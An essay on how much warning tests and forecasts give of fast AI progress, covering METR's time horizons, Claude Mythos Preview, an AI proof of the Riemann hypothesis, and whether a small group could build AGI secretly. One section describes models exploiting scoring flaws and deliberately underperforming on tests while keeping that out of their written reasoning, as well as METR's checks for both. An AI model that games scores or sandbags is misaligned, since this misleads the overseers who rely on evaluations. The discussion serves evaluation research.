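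ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would be the same.

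ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, an apparent speed-up that came from changing the test.

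### Why a change of pace shows late

Suppose the longest time horizon is five hours, and its doubling time suddenly falls from 7 months to 3.6. After t months, the new trend is ahead of the old one by a factor of

2^(t/3.6 − t/7)

This reaches two after about 7.4 months.

| Months after the change | Horizon if it still doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
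| 3 | 6.7 hours | 8.9 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 hours | 15.9 hours | 1.8 |
| 7.4 | 10.4 hours | 20.8 hours | 2.0 |
| 12 | 16.4 hours | 50.4 hours | 3.1 |

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers every horizon in the table. With an estimate that uncertain, we could not tell the two trends apart even after a year.

Better estimates shorten the wait, but it is still substantial. If a typical error is a factor of 1.5 and the old trend is known exactly, a single new model's result is two standard deviations above that trend after 8.7 months. By then the horizon has grown more than fivefold. Results from several models would shorten the wait further if their errors were independent.

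A sudden jump is much easier to detect than a change of pace. If the horizon quadrupled overnight, the first model tested would stand out by more than three standard deviations. So, if they include enough hard tasks, tests are best at catching the kind of jump that most worries people who expect AGI without warning.

The arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, shows how long tests can take to reveal a jump. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and it dated the change to April 2024. The analysis includes a model released on 18 November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after that date. On METR's time horizons, the estimated speed-up was smaller, at 40%, and came in October 2024. Many people saw at once that reasoning models were better at mathematics, but showing that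 the overall trend had changed took much longer. This may be partly because such methods are new. Epoch AI describes its own test as an early attempt, built for the simple case in which progress speeds up at a single moment.

Epoch AI's fuller analysis, in April 2026, fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It used unusual programming problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on that kind of problem, but the measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

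Several other curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasting because one of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date but can look much like a steep straight line for the first year or two.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. In the system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that its own capabilities index showed about six months' worth of progress in about three months. Progress returned to roughly the earlier rate with the next model.

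One explanation is that Mythos Preview was much larger than the models before it. A company that suddenly spends far more on one training run gets a one-time jump in capability, and after that its models improve at the usual pace. Another is that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers get more done. That advantage should last, and probably grow, since each better model would be more help with the next. The two explanations have very different consequences for AGI, but Mythos Preview's score would be the same under either.

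The two explanations imply different scores for the next model, and the return to the earlier rate is weak evidence for size. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which is almost six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If Anthropic's scores had similar, independent errors, the measured gain between two models would typically be off by about two and a half months of progress. Over a three-month gap, a lasting doubling of pace would produce six months of progress at the earlier rate, while a one-off step would be followed by three. A measured gain of three months therefore favours the one-off step by only about two to one.

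The pace may also not have changed. If the index scored Mythos Preview too high, the gain up to it would look too fast and the gain after it too slow, which is the pattern Anthropic saw. Similar patterns have appeared before in a trend that looks straight over a longer period. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose by 6.0 points in the 96 days between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, then by 2.0 points in the 104 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress in three months, followed by less than two months of progress in more than three. Anyone who had announced an acceleration in December 2024 and a slowdown in March 2025 would have been reacting to the normal unevenness of releases.

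Later evidence makes it less likely that the faster progress was only a one-off step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, probably mostly because of help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Three extra months of progress from Mythos Preview would raise a year's total from 12 months to 15, or 1.25 times the usual rate, so other models must have contributed if METR's central estimate is right. Even this uncertain estimate required another half a year of models and access to Anthropic's internal data.

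### When tests run out of hard tasks

METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's well-known chart might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

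This ceiling exists because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model succeeds at almost everything, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the test, and the data give little indication of how much longer. For example, if a model completes eight of ten tasks longer than 16 hours, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from 44% to 97%, so its horizon could be about the length of those tasks or many times longer. Cotra adds that METR had to guess how long people would take more often on its longest tasks than on shorter ones, which makes the estimates for the best models even less reliable.

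A ceiling on test scores is particularly bad for detecting jumps because it hides the size of large gains. In May 2026, a model with a time horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 hours would both have done very well on METR's tasks.

In November, METR introduced new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which let its tests measure more capable models. From results on these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding tasks and on optimisation tasks, which involve making a program run faster or score higher. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

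The new tasks arrived a little over six months after the notice. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 over that period, while the public chart could not measure it reliably.

Each further increase in task length will cost more. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take a working month, METR would have to pay for five years of skilled work. METR also normally takes its times from the people who succeeded, so human times stop being a useful measure of difficulty once most people fail at a task that a model can do.

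METR cannot test every model. In spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on its page as recent models without a time horizon, and told readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Work that is hard to score

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas real jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that nobody has fully specified. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than relying only on automatic checks.

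Developers have also trained their models most heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's analysis mostly cover such tasks, in programming and mathematics, so AI may have improved less at everything else than those measures suggest. A jump on them would be good evidence of a jump in those subjects but weaker evidence of progress toward AGI.

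For its November study, METR added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's own staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the attempt to measure creative work but said that much more was needed.

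Designing a useful test of AI is a fair sample of an AI researcher's work, so the score of zero is a reason to doubt that models could already replace one. But the score is poorly suited to giving warning, because models could get much closer to designing a useful test and still score zero. METR would learn more if staff rated how much work each design still needed.

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He estimated from Epoch AI's index that the best model of early September 2026 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal research work. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. If he is right, a jump on benchmarks could leave most research work unchanged.

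The comparison is rough because Naam converted index scores into time horizons instead of using horizons METR had measured, and because OpenAI and METR counted different things. OpenAI's researchers may also give AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the two kinds of evidence can give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred for the length of task AI can reliably do, so a forecaster who uses only one of them is likely to be surprised.

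### Models that cheat or hold back

All these measurements depend on the model trying to do the task as the testers intended. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring gets a result that is too high, so a model that is merely better at finding such flaws could produce a false jump. It is more dangerous if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because a real jump could then look like ordinary progress.

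METR looked for both when it tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered questions about whether anything in the model's training would make the results misleading.

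The check was useful, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what it was doing. A model that could hide its abilities throughout a test might also keep the plan out of that reasoning. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models became more capable.

### How much warning the tests gave

Anthropic's staff could see the result for Mythos Preview as soon as they ran their index on it. Readers of the system card learned of it in April. People who relied on METR's chart had to wait until 8 May, and the estimate they got was in the range that METR called unreliable. The underlying faster pace of progress took longer to establish, since METR published its estimate of that pace about a year after it began.

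Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. If they are right, a change of pace that begins now and takes a year to confirm might be confirmed only after that AI exists. A developer that tests its models every few weeks during training would know sooner, though its estimates would still have wide margins of error.

The public warning has at least reached people who can act on it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because of METR's chart. Enthusiasts cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close, and people worried about AI cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. *MIT Technology Review* has called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and it doesn't measure how close either outcome is.

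## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that a few people had named beforehand as a sign of dangerous AI. Because a proof is either correct or not, it is a clearer sign than a benchmark score, whose meaning people can dispute for months. We can therefore check how much warning there was and whether people accepted the sign when it came.

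### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They get rarer as numbers get larger, and in the late 1700s Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula for how quickly. In modern terms, a number near x has a chance of about 1/ln x of being prime. This predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, which is only about 38,000 too many.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes with random numbers. If each number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime, the count of primes up to n would usually differ from its expected value by no more than roughly √n, which is a million when n is a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis is that the actual count of primes always stays about this close to that expected value.

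Bernhard Riemann wrote about the zeta function, which takes in one number and gives out another. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* compares the error in Gauss's formula to a musical note made of many harmonics. Each harmonic comes from a "zero", an input for which the zeta function gives 0, and the real part of that input sets the harmonic's loudness. Riemann guessed that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly ½, which would put them on a single "critical line" and make every harmonic equally loud.

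Mathematicians had long believed this, and hundreds of papers begin by assuming it. What they lacked was a proof.

### A sign named in advance

At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, a journalist asked some mathematicians whether they really wouldn't care if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said that an AI that could prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Scientific American published the remark in May 2026, six months before the proof, so nobody could have changed it to fit the outcome.

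Mathematicians had good reason to think a proof would take exceptional ability. James Maynard of Oxford, a leading expert on primes, expected it to need a great deal of new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about what else an AI that could prove it could do. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He adds that AI might have solved other famous problems because they happened to be easy for it, but people had picked this one out beforehand. This partly answers the objection that led people to stop counting chess and Go as signs of AGI, which was that those games happened to be easy for AI.

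Yudkowsky also says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign more often than any other problem. This claim is harder to confirm. The mathematician Olle Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as an example, but when he checked, he found that it was about P versus NP (Häggström 2026, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Sutherland's remark was made over coffee and came with no plan for what anyone should do if such an AI appeared.

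### From May to October

In May 2026 hardly anyone was working on the hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told Scientific American that nothing was happening and that he didn't expect anything to. Two years earlier, Maynard and Larry Guth had made the biggest advance in decades, but Maynard described it as a workaround and had no good idea how to start on the hypothesis itself. That same month, AI produced a notable result on the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

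In August Anthropic described what happened when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents that ran numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. It still didn't find a proof, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

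The experts were impressed but did not think a proof was any closer. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one, and Maynard saw "no pathway" from them to a proof. *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Scientific American article that quoted him, opened by saying that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week before. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share of them could still lie off it.

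The experts may well have been right about the techniques, since the eventual proof came from a different method. But an Anthropic model had the proof about fourteen weeks later. The experts had judged whether this piece of mathematics led to a proof, while a forecaster needed to know what other approaches the AI that produced it, or the next one, might try.

In September OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. Like the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, mentions the argument over credit that followed OpenAI's announcement.

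On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, thought the date might be the most important in the history of mathematics. One manuscript proved that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies within 3/8 of the critical line. Mathematicians had previously known only that each was less than 1/2 away. Aaronson thought this result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have.

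By another measure, OpenAI's result was still far from the full hypothesis. A zero with real part β can make an estimate of the number of primes up to n wrong by roughly n^β. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's result limits the error in estimating that number to roughly 10⁸⁸, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10⁵⁰. Nobody could have predicted from either comparison that the rest would take six weeks.

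### The last six weeks

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. His announcement included a timeline that Claude had put together afterwards from their work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | An argument in OpenAI's release, which Alpöge recognises as a form of Stepanov's method |
| 9 October | A calculation on a special kind of elliptic curve |
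| From 19 October | A new way to prove a known relative of the hypothesis |
| 20 October | A switch to working directly with a sum over the primes |
| 16 November | A proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version |

Sergei Stepanov's method had proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, as (x − 1)³ does at x = 1. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this method has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Claude's decisive idea was to imitate it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain's length grows as the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum over the primes up to a million would need about 1,000 links.

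As a student, Alpöge planned to work on the problem decades later. By his account, he became sure that it would be solved only once he had the new proof of the known related result, so even he had at most about four weeks' notice. He also recalls realising earlier that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved, after seeing how accurately AI handled another difficult kind of equation. He already knew the outcome when he gave these accounts, but they fit the pattern of flight and fission, where the people doing the work knew first. OpenAI had published the argument that started the search, but very few people could have seen where it led.

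Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code, without a paper. The code is for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the exact statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's library, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step. Sutherland kept a public record of the checks.

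Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000. The proof is so long, and draws on so many parts of number theory, that nobody could have listed its steps in May and ticked them off as they were completed.

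### What forecasters expected

| When | Forecaster | Forecast for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Metaculus, median | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Days before the announcement | Metaculus, median | 2035 |
| November 2026 | Claude | 0.05% within 40 days |

Tao is among the most respected living mathematicians, but Häggström took Tao's date from someone else's social media post. Claude's forecast comes from an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted. Claude added that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated".

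An older forecast looks a little better. In February 2025, 14 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave about a 39% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium problem on its own before 2030, with a median of December 2033. (Their question also requires publication in a journal, and Alpöge guided much of the work, so the Riemann proof may not count.)

These forecasts are easier to compare if we convert each into the chance of a proof within 40 days, about the length of Alpöge and Claude's search. If the hazard rate is constant, that chance is 1 − 0.5^(40 days / median wait).

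| Basis for the forecast | Chance within 40 days | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's answer | 0.05% | about 150 years |
| Only that the problem had been open for 167 years | 0.05% | 167 years |
| Metaculus's median of 2035 | 0.8% | about 9 years |
| One of six open Millennium problems falling in nine months | 2.4% | about 3 years |

Claude's answer is close to what someone would give if they knew how old the problem was but had heard nothing about 2026. Metaculus's median implies a probability above the limit beyond which Claude said a forecast would be badly miscalibrated, although the implied probability would be lower if forecasters expected the hazard rate to rise.

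The estimate in the last row uses only news that was public by the end of September. Six Millennium problems were open when the year began, and Navier–Stokes fell in September. That is one success in 4.5 problem-years, or about a 20% chance a year for each problem. The estimate is crude because it rests on a single event, and it is much easier to think of in hindsight. Still, it suggests that the earlier results could have warned a forecaster to expect a proof within a few years, although the chance of one within 40 days was only about one in forty.

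### Why the forecasts moved slowly

Part of the delay on Metaculus was probably an illusion because, as Mowshowitz points out, many forecasters do not keep their entries up to date. Their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A median is especially slow to show such a change. Suppose 100 people have all entered 2045, and 45 of them change their answer to 2029 after reading the October news. The median is still 2045. If six more do the same, it falls to 2029. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

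Even up-to-date forecasters had little evidence beyond the opinions of number theorists, who saw no route to a proof. Those opinions were sound evidence about how soon people would find one, but much weaker evidence about how soon an AI would if it could try hundreds of ideas in a few days and draw on nearly every branch of the subject.

AI forecasters may inherit the same caution. Claude was sceptical of its own chances in August, and Anthropic thought this might be because it had learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI is limited. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake in November was ignoring that somebody was asking about a proof. If people are 100 times as likely to ask about a proof when one has just appeared, the question alone should raise the estimated chance that one has appeared from 0.05% to about 5%.

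Some people were less surprised. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. One reader of Aaronson's blog had bet another a penny that the hypothesis would be settled by the end of 2027, but with so many people making predictions online, a few were bound to be right.

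### How people received the sign

Mathematicians accepted the proof within days, but few treated it as the warning Sutherland's remark had suggested. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed it last of three new results because mathematicians had digested it least. The other two, which Alpöge and colleagues had also obtained with heavy use of AI, were about the equations of fluid flow. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to understand.

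In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the news "Amazing!" and wrote mostly about understanding and credit. Persiflage expected many more results of similar importance if AI progressed as much in the next year as it had in the last, and mentioned only in a footnote that an AI catastrophe might end the world, which would make the discussion "somewhat irrelevant".

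Much of the public argument was about people competing with machines. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted *Hurried Announcement* (2026) with a draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had been checking Masullo's draft for months, called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage disagreed and thought Vakil's post had encouraged the press to describe the events as a battle.

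Most of the people who read the proof as a warning were already worried. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That is too low for a bomb, but it shows that the company has a process that might enrich it further. Häggström thought the best AI might be able to start improving itself within months.

This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2017. Almost everyone agreed that the event had happened, but they disagreed about what it meant. These reactions come from only the first eight days or so, though. If Katja Grace is right that concern spreads as people compare impressions, it is too early to say that the sign failed.

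### Was the problem easier than it looked?

One reply to Yudkowsky and Häggström is that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. This reply has some support. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a check of a shortened version dated 25 November, five days after the original. If Masullo's 940-page manuscript turned out to be correct, it would show that one person could prove the hypothesis without AI. But Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has many problems, and Persiflage doubts that it will work.

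Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted the point but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier to prove than expected, far more efficient ways to build AI may also be easier to find than expected.

Soares's answer seems like a good reason to be less confident. People judged the hypothesis hard because generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, and they judge AI research hard on a much shorter record. But it doesn't follow that both estimates are wrong by the same amount. An AI can use Lean to check a proof without any experiment, while testing a new training method may take weeks of expensive computing. AI research also includes choosing what to test, and METR's staff had found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The proof is therefore strong evidence about problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and with certainty,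 but weaker evidence about the rest of the work that AGI would have to do.

### The market on P versus NP

Traders reacted much faster to the proof than forecasters had to earlier results. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The writer Patrick McKenzie noticed that traders on a real-money prediction market had raised the chance of it being settled before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in a week. That jump is reasonable only if the Riemann proof is about 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be settled by then as if it won't.

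Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, but thought that 5% had been too low. The market's prices were also inconsistent with a constant hazard rate. A rate that reaches 50% by the end of 2027 would give only about a 6% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, but the market gave 16%. Traders may have been excited, or they may have suspected that somebody already had a proof and was waiting to announce it, as Alpöge had done for four days.

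## Whether a small group could build AGI in secret

Levent Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for four days before he announced it. Building AGI would probably take more people, equipment and time, which would give outsiders more chances to notice. Well-known AI companies also keep models to themselves for a while, but outsiders know to watch them. Outsiders would get less warning from a project they did not know existed.

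### What outsiders saw of the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, far too many to go unnoticed. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about a huge unexplained plant in Washington State, but dropped the matter at the Secretary of War's request. In March 1944 *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story that described a uranium bomb accurately enough to alarm security officers, though the story drew on published physics. Some outsiders could tell that a large project was under way, and others could work out that a bomb was possible, but few could connect the two.

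The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was serving in an air force squadron when he detected secret work on a nuclear bomb from a gap in published research. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he saw that articles on uranium had stopped appearing in foreign journals, and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in 1942. The Linda Hall Library, which specialises in the history of science, says the gap lasted two years. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, so chance could hardly explain it.

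Flerov's letter came three years before Hiroshima, but Soviet spies in Britain had already passed on a report about the bomb in 1941. German physicists could have noticed the same gap in the journals, yet when Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it. Flerov's method would work less well on AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so one more unpublished result would not stand out.

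American intelligence then misjudged the Soviet bomb. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The CIA repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The Nuclear Museum records that Flerov was present. The test came 14 months after the July estimate, when the analysts had thought 24 months barely possible and 60 likely.

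The analysts had warned readers that such estimates were "at best educated guesswork". The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, adds that the analysts were so preoccupied with broader Soviet intentions that nuclear work became a marginal part of their job. Still, they knew that the project existed, what it was for and that its goal was achievable. Someone trying to estimate when a hidden AGI project would succeed might know none of this.

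The Americans did much better at detecting the Soviet test than at predicting it. Experts had thought it impossible to track Soviet nuclear weapons from a distance, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, but an interim monitoring network was operating by spring 1949. On 9 September, 11 days after the test, the director of central intelligence gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, notes that the report's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia.

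Anyone looking for a hidden AI project has to find it while it is being built or wait until somebody uses the result. When a company finishes training a model, there is nothing like the radioactive debris from a bomb test, which aircraft can collect thousands of miles away.

### A method that needs little computing

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the fullest recent case that a few people could build AGI. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make brain-like AI safe, thinks large language models will never reach AGI. He cites the human cortex as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and this one design has let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Nobody knows what learning method the cortex uses, but Byrnes argues that it must be fairly simple, because the instructions for a whole brain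 fit in the genome.

Byrnes guesses that such a method could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would finish in about ten weeks. On these figures, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to do the training once somebody knows how.

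Separately from his guess about computing, Byrnes thinks that getting from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to one that far surpasses people might take zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the same gap at millions of person-years.

His reason is that language models start by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but inherently limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. A brain-like AI would therefore be worse than existing products for most of its development, and few people would buy it or write about it.

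Byrnes expects at least some of this to happen in the open, because he thinks the researchers who matter most are experimenting with small models and publishing their papers and code. So a government could have the decisive paper in its files and not recognise it, much as physicists overlooked Ida Noddack's early suggestion of fission.

Some important ideas in AI started small. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in less than a week. The first transformers, in 2017, took up to three and a half days to train on eight chips. But transformers did not show the abilities that made people take them seriously until three years later, when OpenAI used about 13,000 times as many operations to train GPT-3.

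Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, which agrees with AI Impacts' historical data. Christiano argues that a worse version should come first. Byrnes replies that some obstacle would have to let that version do impressive work but keep it from surpassing people throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. That is a fair challenge, though people often fail to foresee what will hold a project up. The Wright brothers, for example, did not expect to have to correct the published figures on lift.

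Readers raised other objections in replies to *Foom and Doom 1*. One accepted that AI could become much more efficient but thought the claim about a small group that few people are tracking rested only on Byrnes's intuition. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match it but don't do much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that all of these designs might share the same flaw. A third reader hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, so people could watch one improve.

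Another commenter gave a reason to consider low-cost AGI even if Byrnes's figure is much too low. The commenter estimated very roughly that a human brain does 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, about as many as it took to train GPT-3 and over a hundred times Byrnes's guess. That much computing cost around $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many small companies could afford several attempts. But the commenter thought that cheap computing and growing investment should not by themselves raise anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

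Events since 2025 have weakened part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to remain research tools like search engines, and he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a hard problem that might have a short, elegant answer. A language model from one of the world's best-funded AI companies has since proved it, but the proof is extremely long. The cortex is still good evidence that a more efficient method is possible, but if AI finds that method, the companies with the most AI researchers are likely to find it first.

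### Starting from a model that anyone can download

A small group could start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model's developer would already have paid for most of the computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train its open model V3, and only about $294,000 more to turn it into the reasoning model R1, which could complete far longer chains of steps. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

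Some proposed rules take this head start into account. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI. One would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. About 29 H100s could do 10²³ operations in 100 days.

Open-weight models make it cheaper for a small group to reach any given level of ability. They do much less to help it get there first, because known companies can download the same models and also have better ones of their own and far more chips.

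### How many chips a large run takes

If AGI needs a training run like those of the largest companies, the arithmetic is much less favourable to a small group. The number of chips is

operations / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known runs in 2025, needs about 145,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so this run would draw roughly 190 megawatts.

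More recent figures change the total somewhat. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that an H100 in use draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds 60%. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and, on the same assumptions, draws about 18 kilowatts including cooling. The table shows how many chips and how much power a 100-day run would need.

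| Operations | H100 chips | Power | B200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 289,000 | 460 MW | 129,000 | 290 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 230 MW | 64,000 | 150 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 | 23 MW | 6,400 | 15 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 | 2.3 MW | 640 | 1.5 MW |
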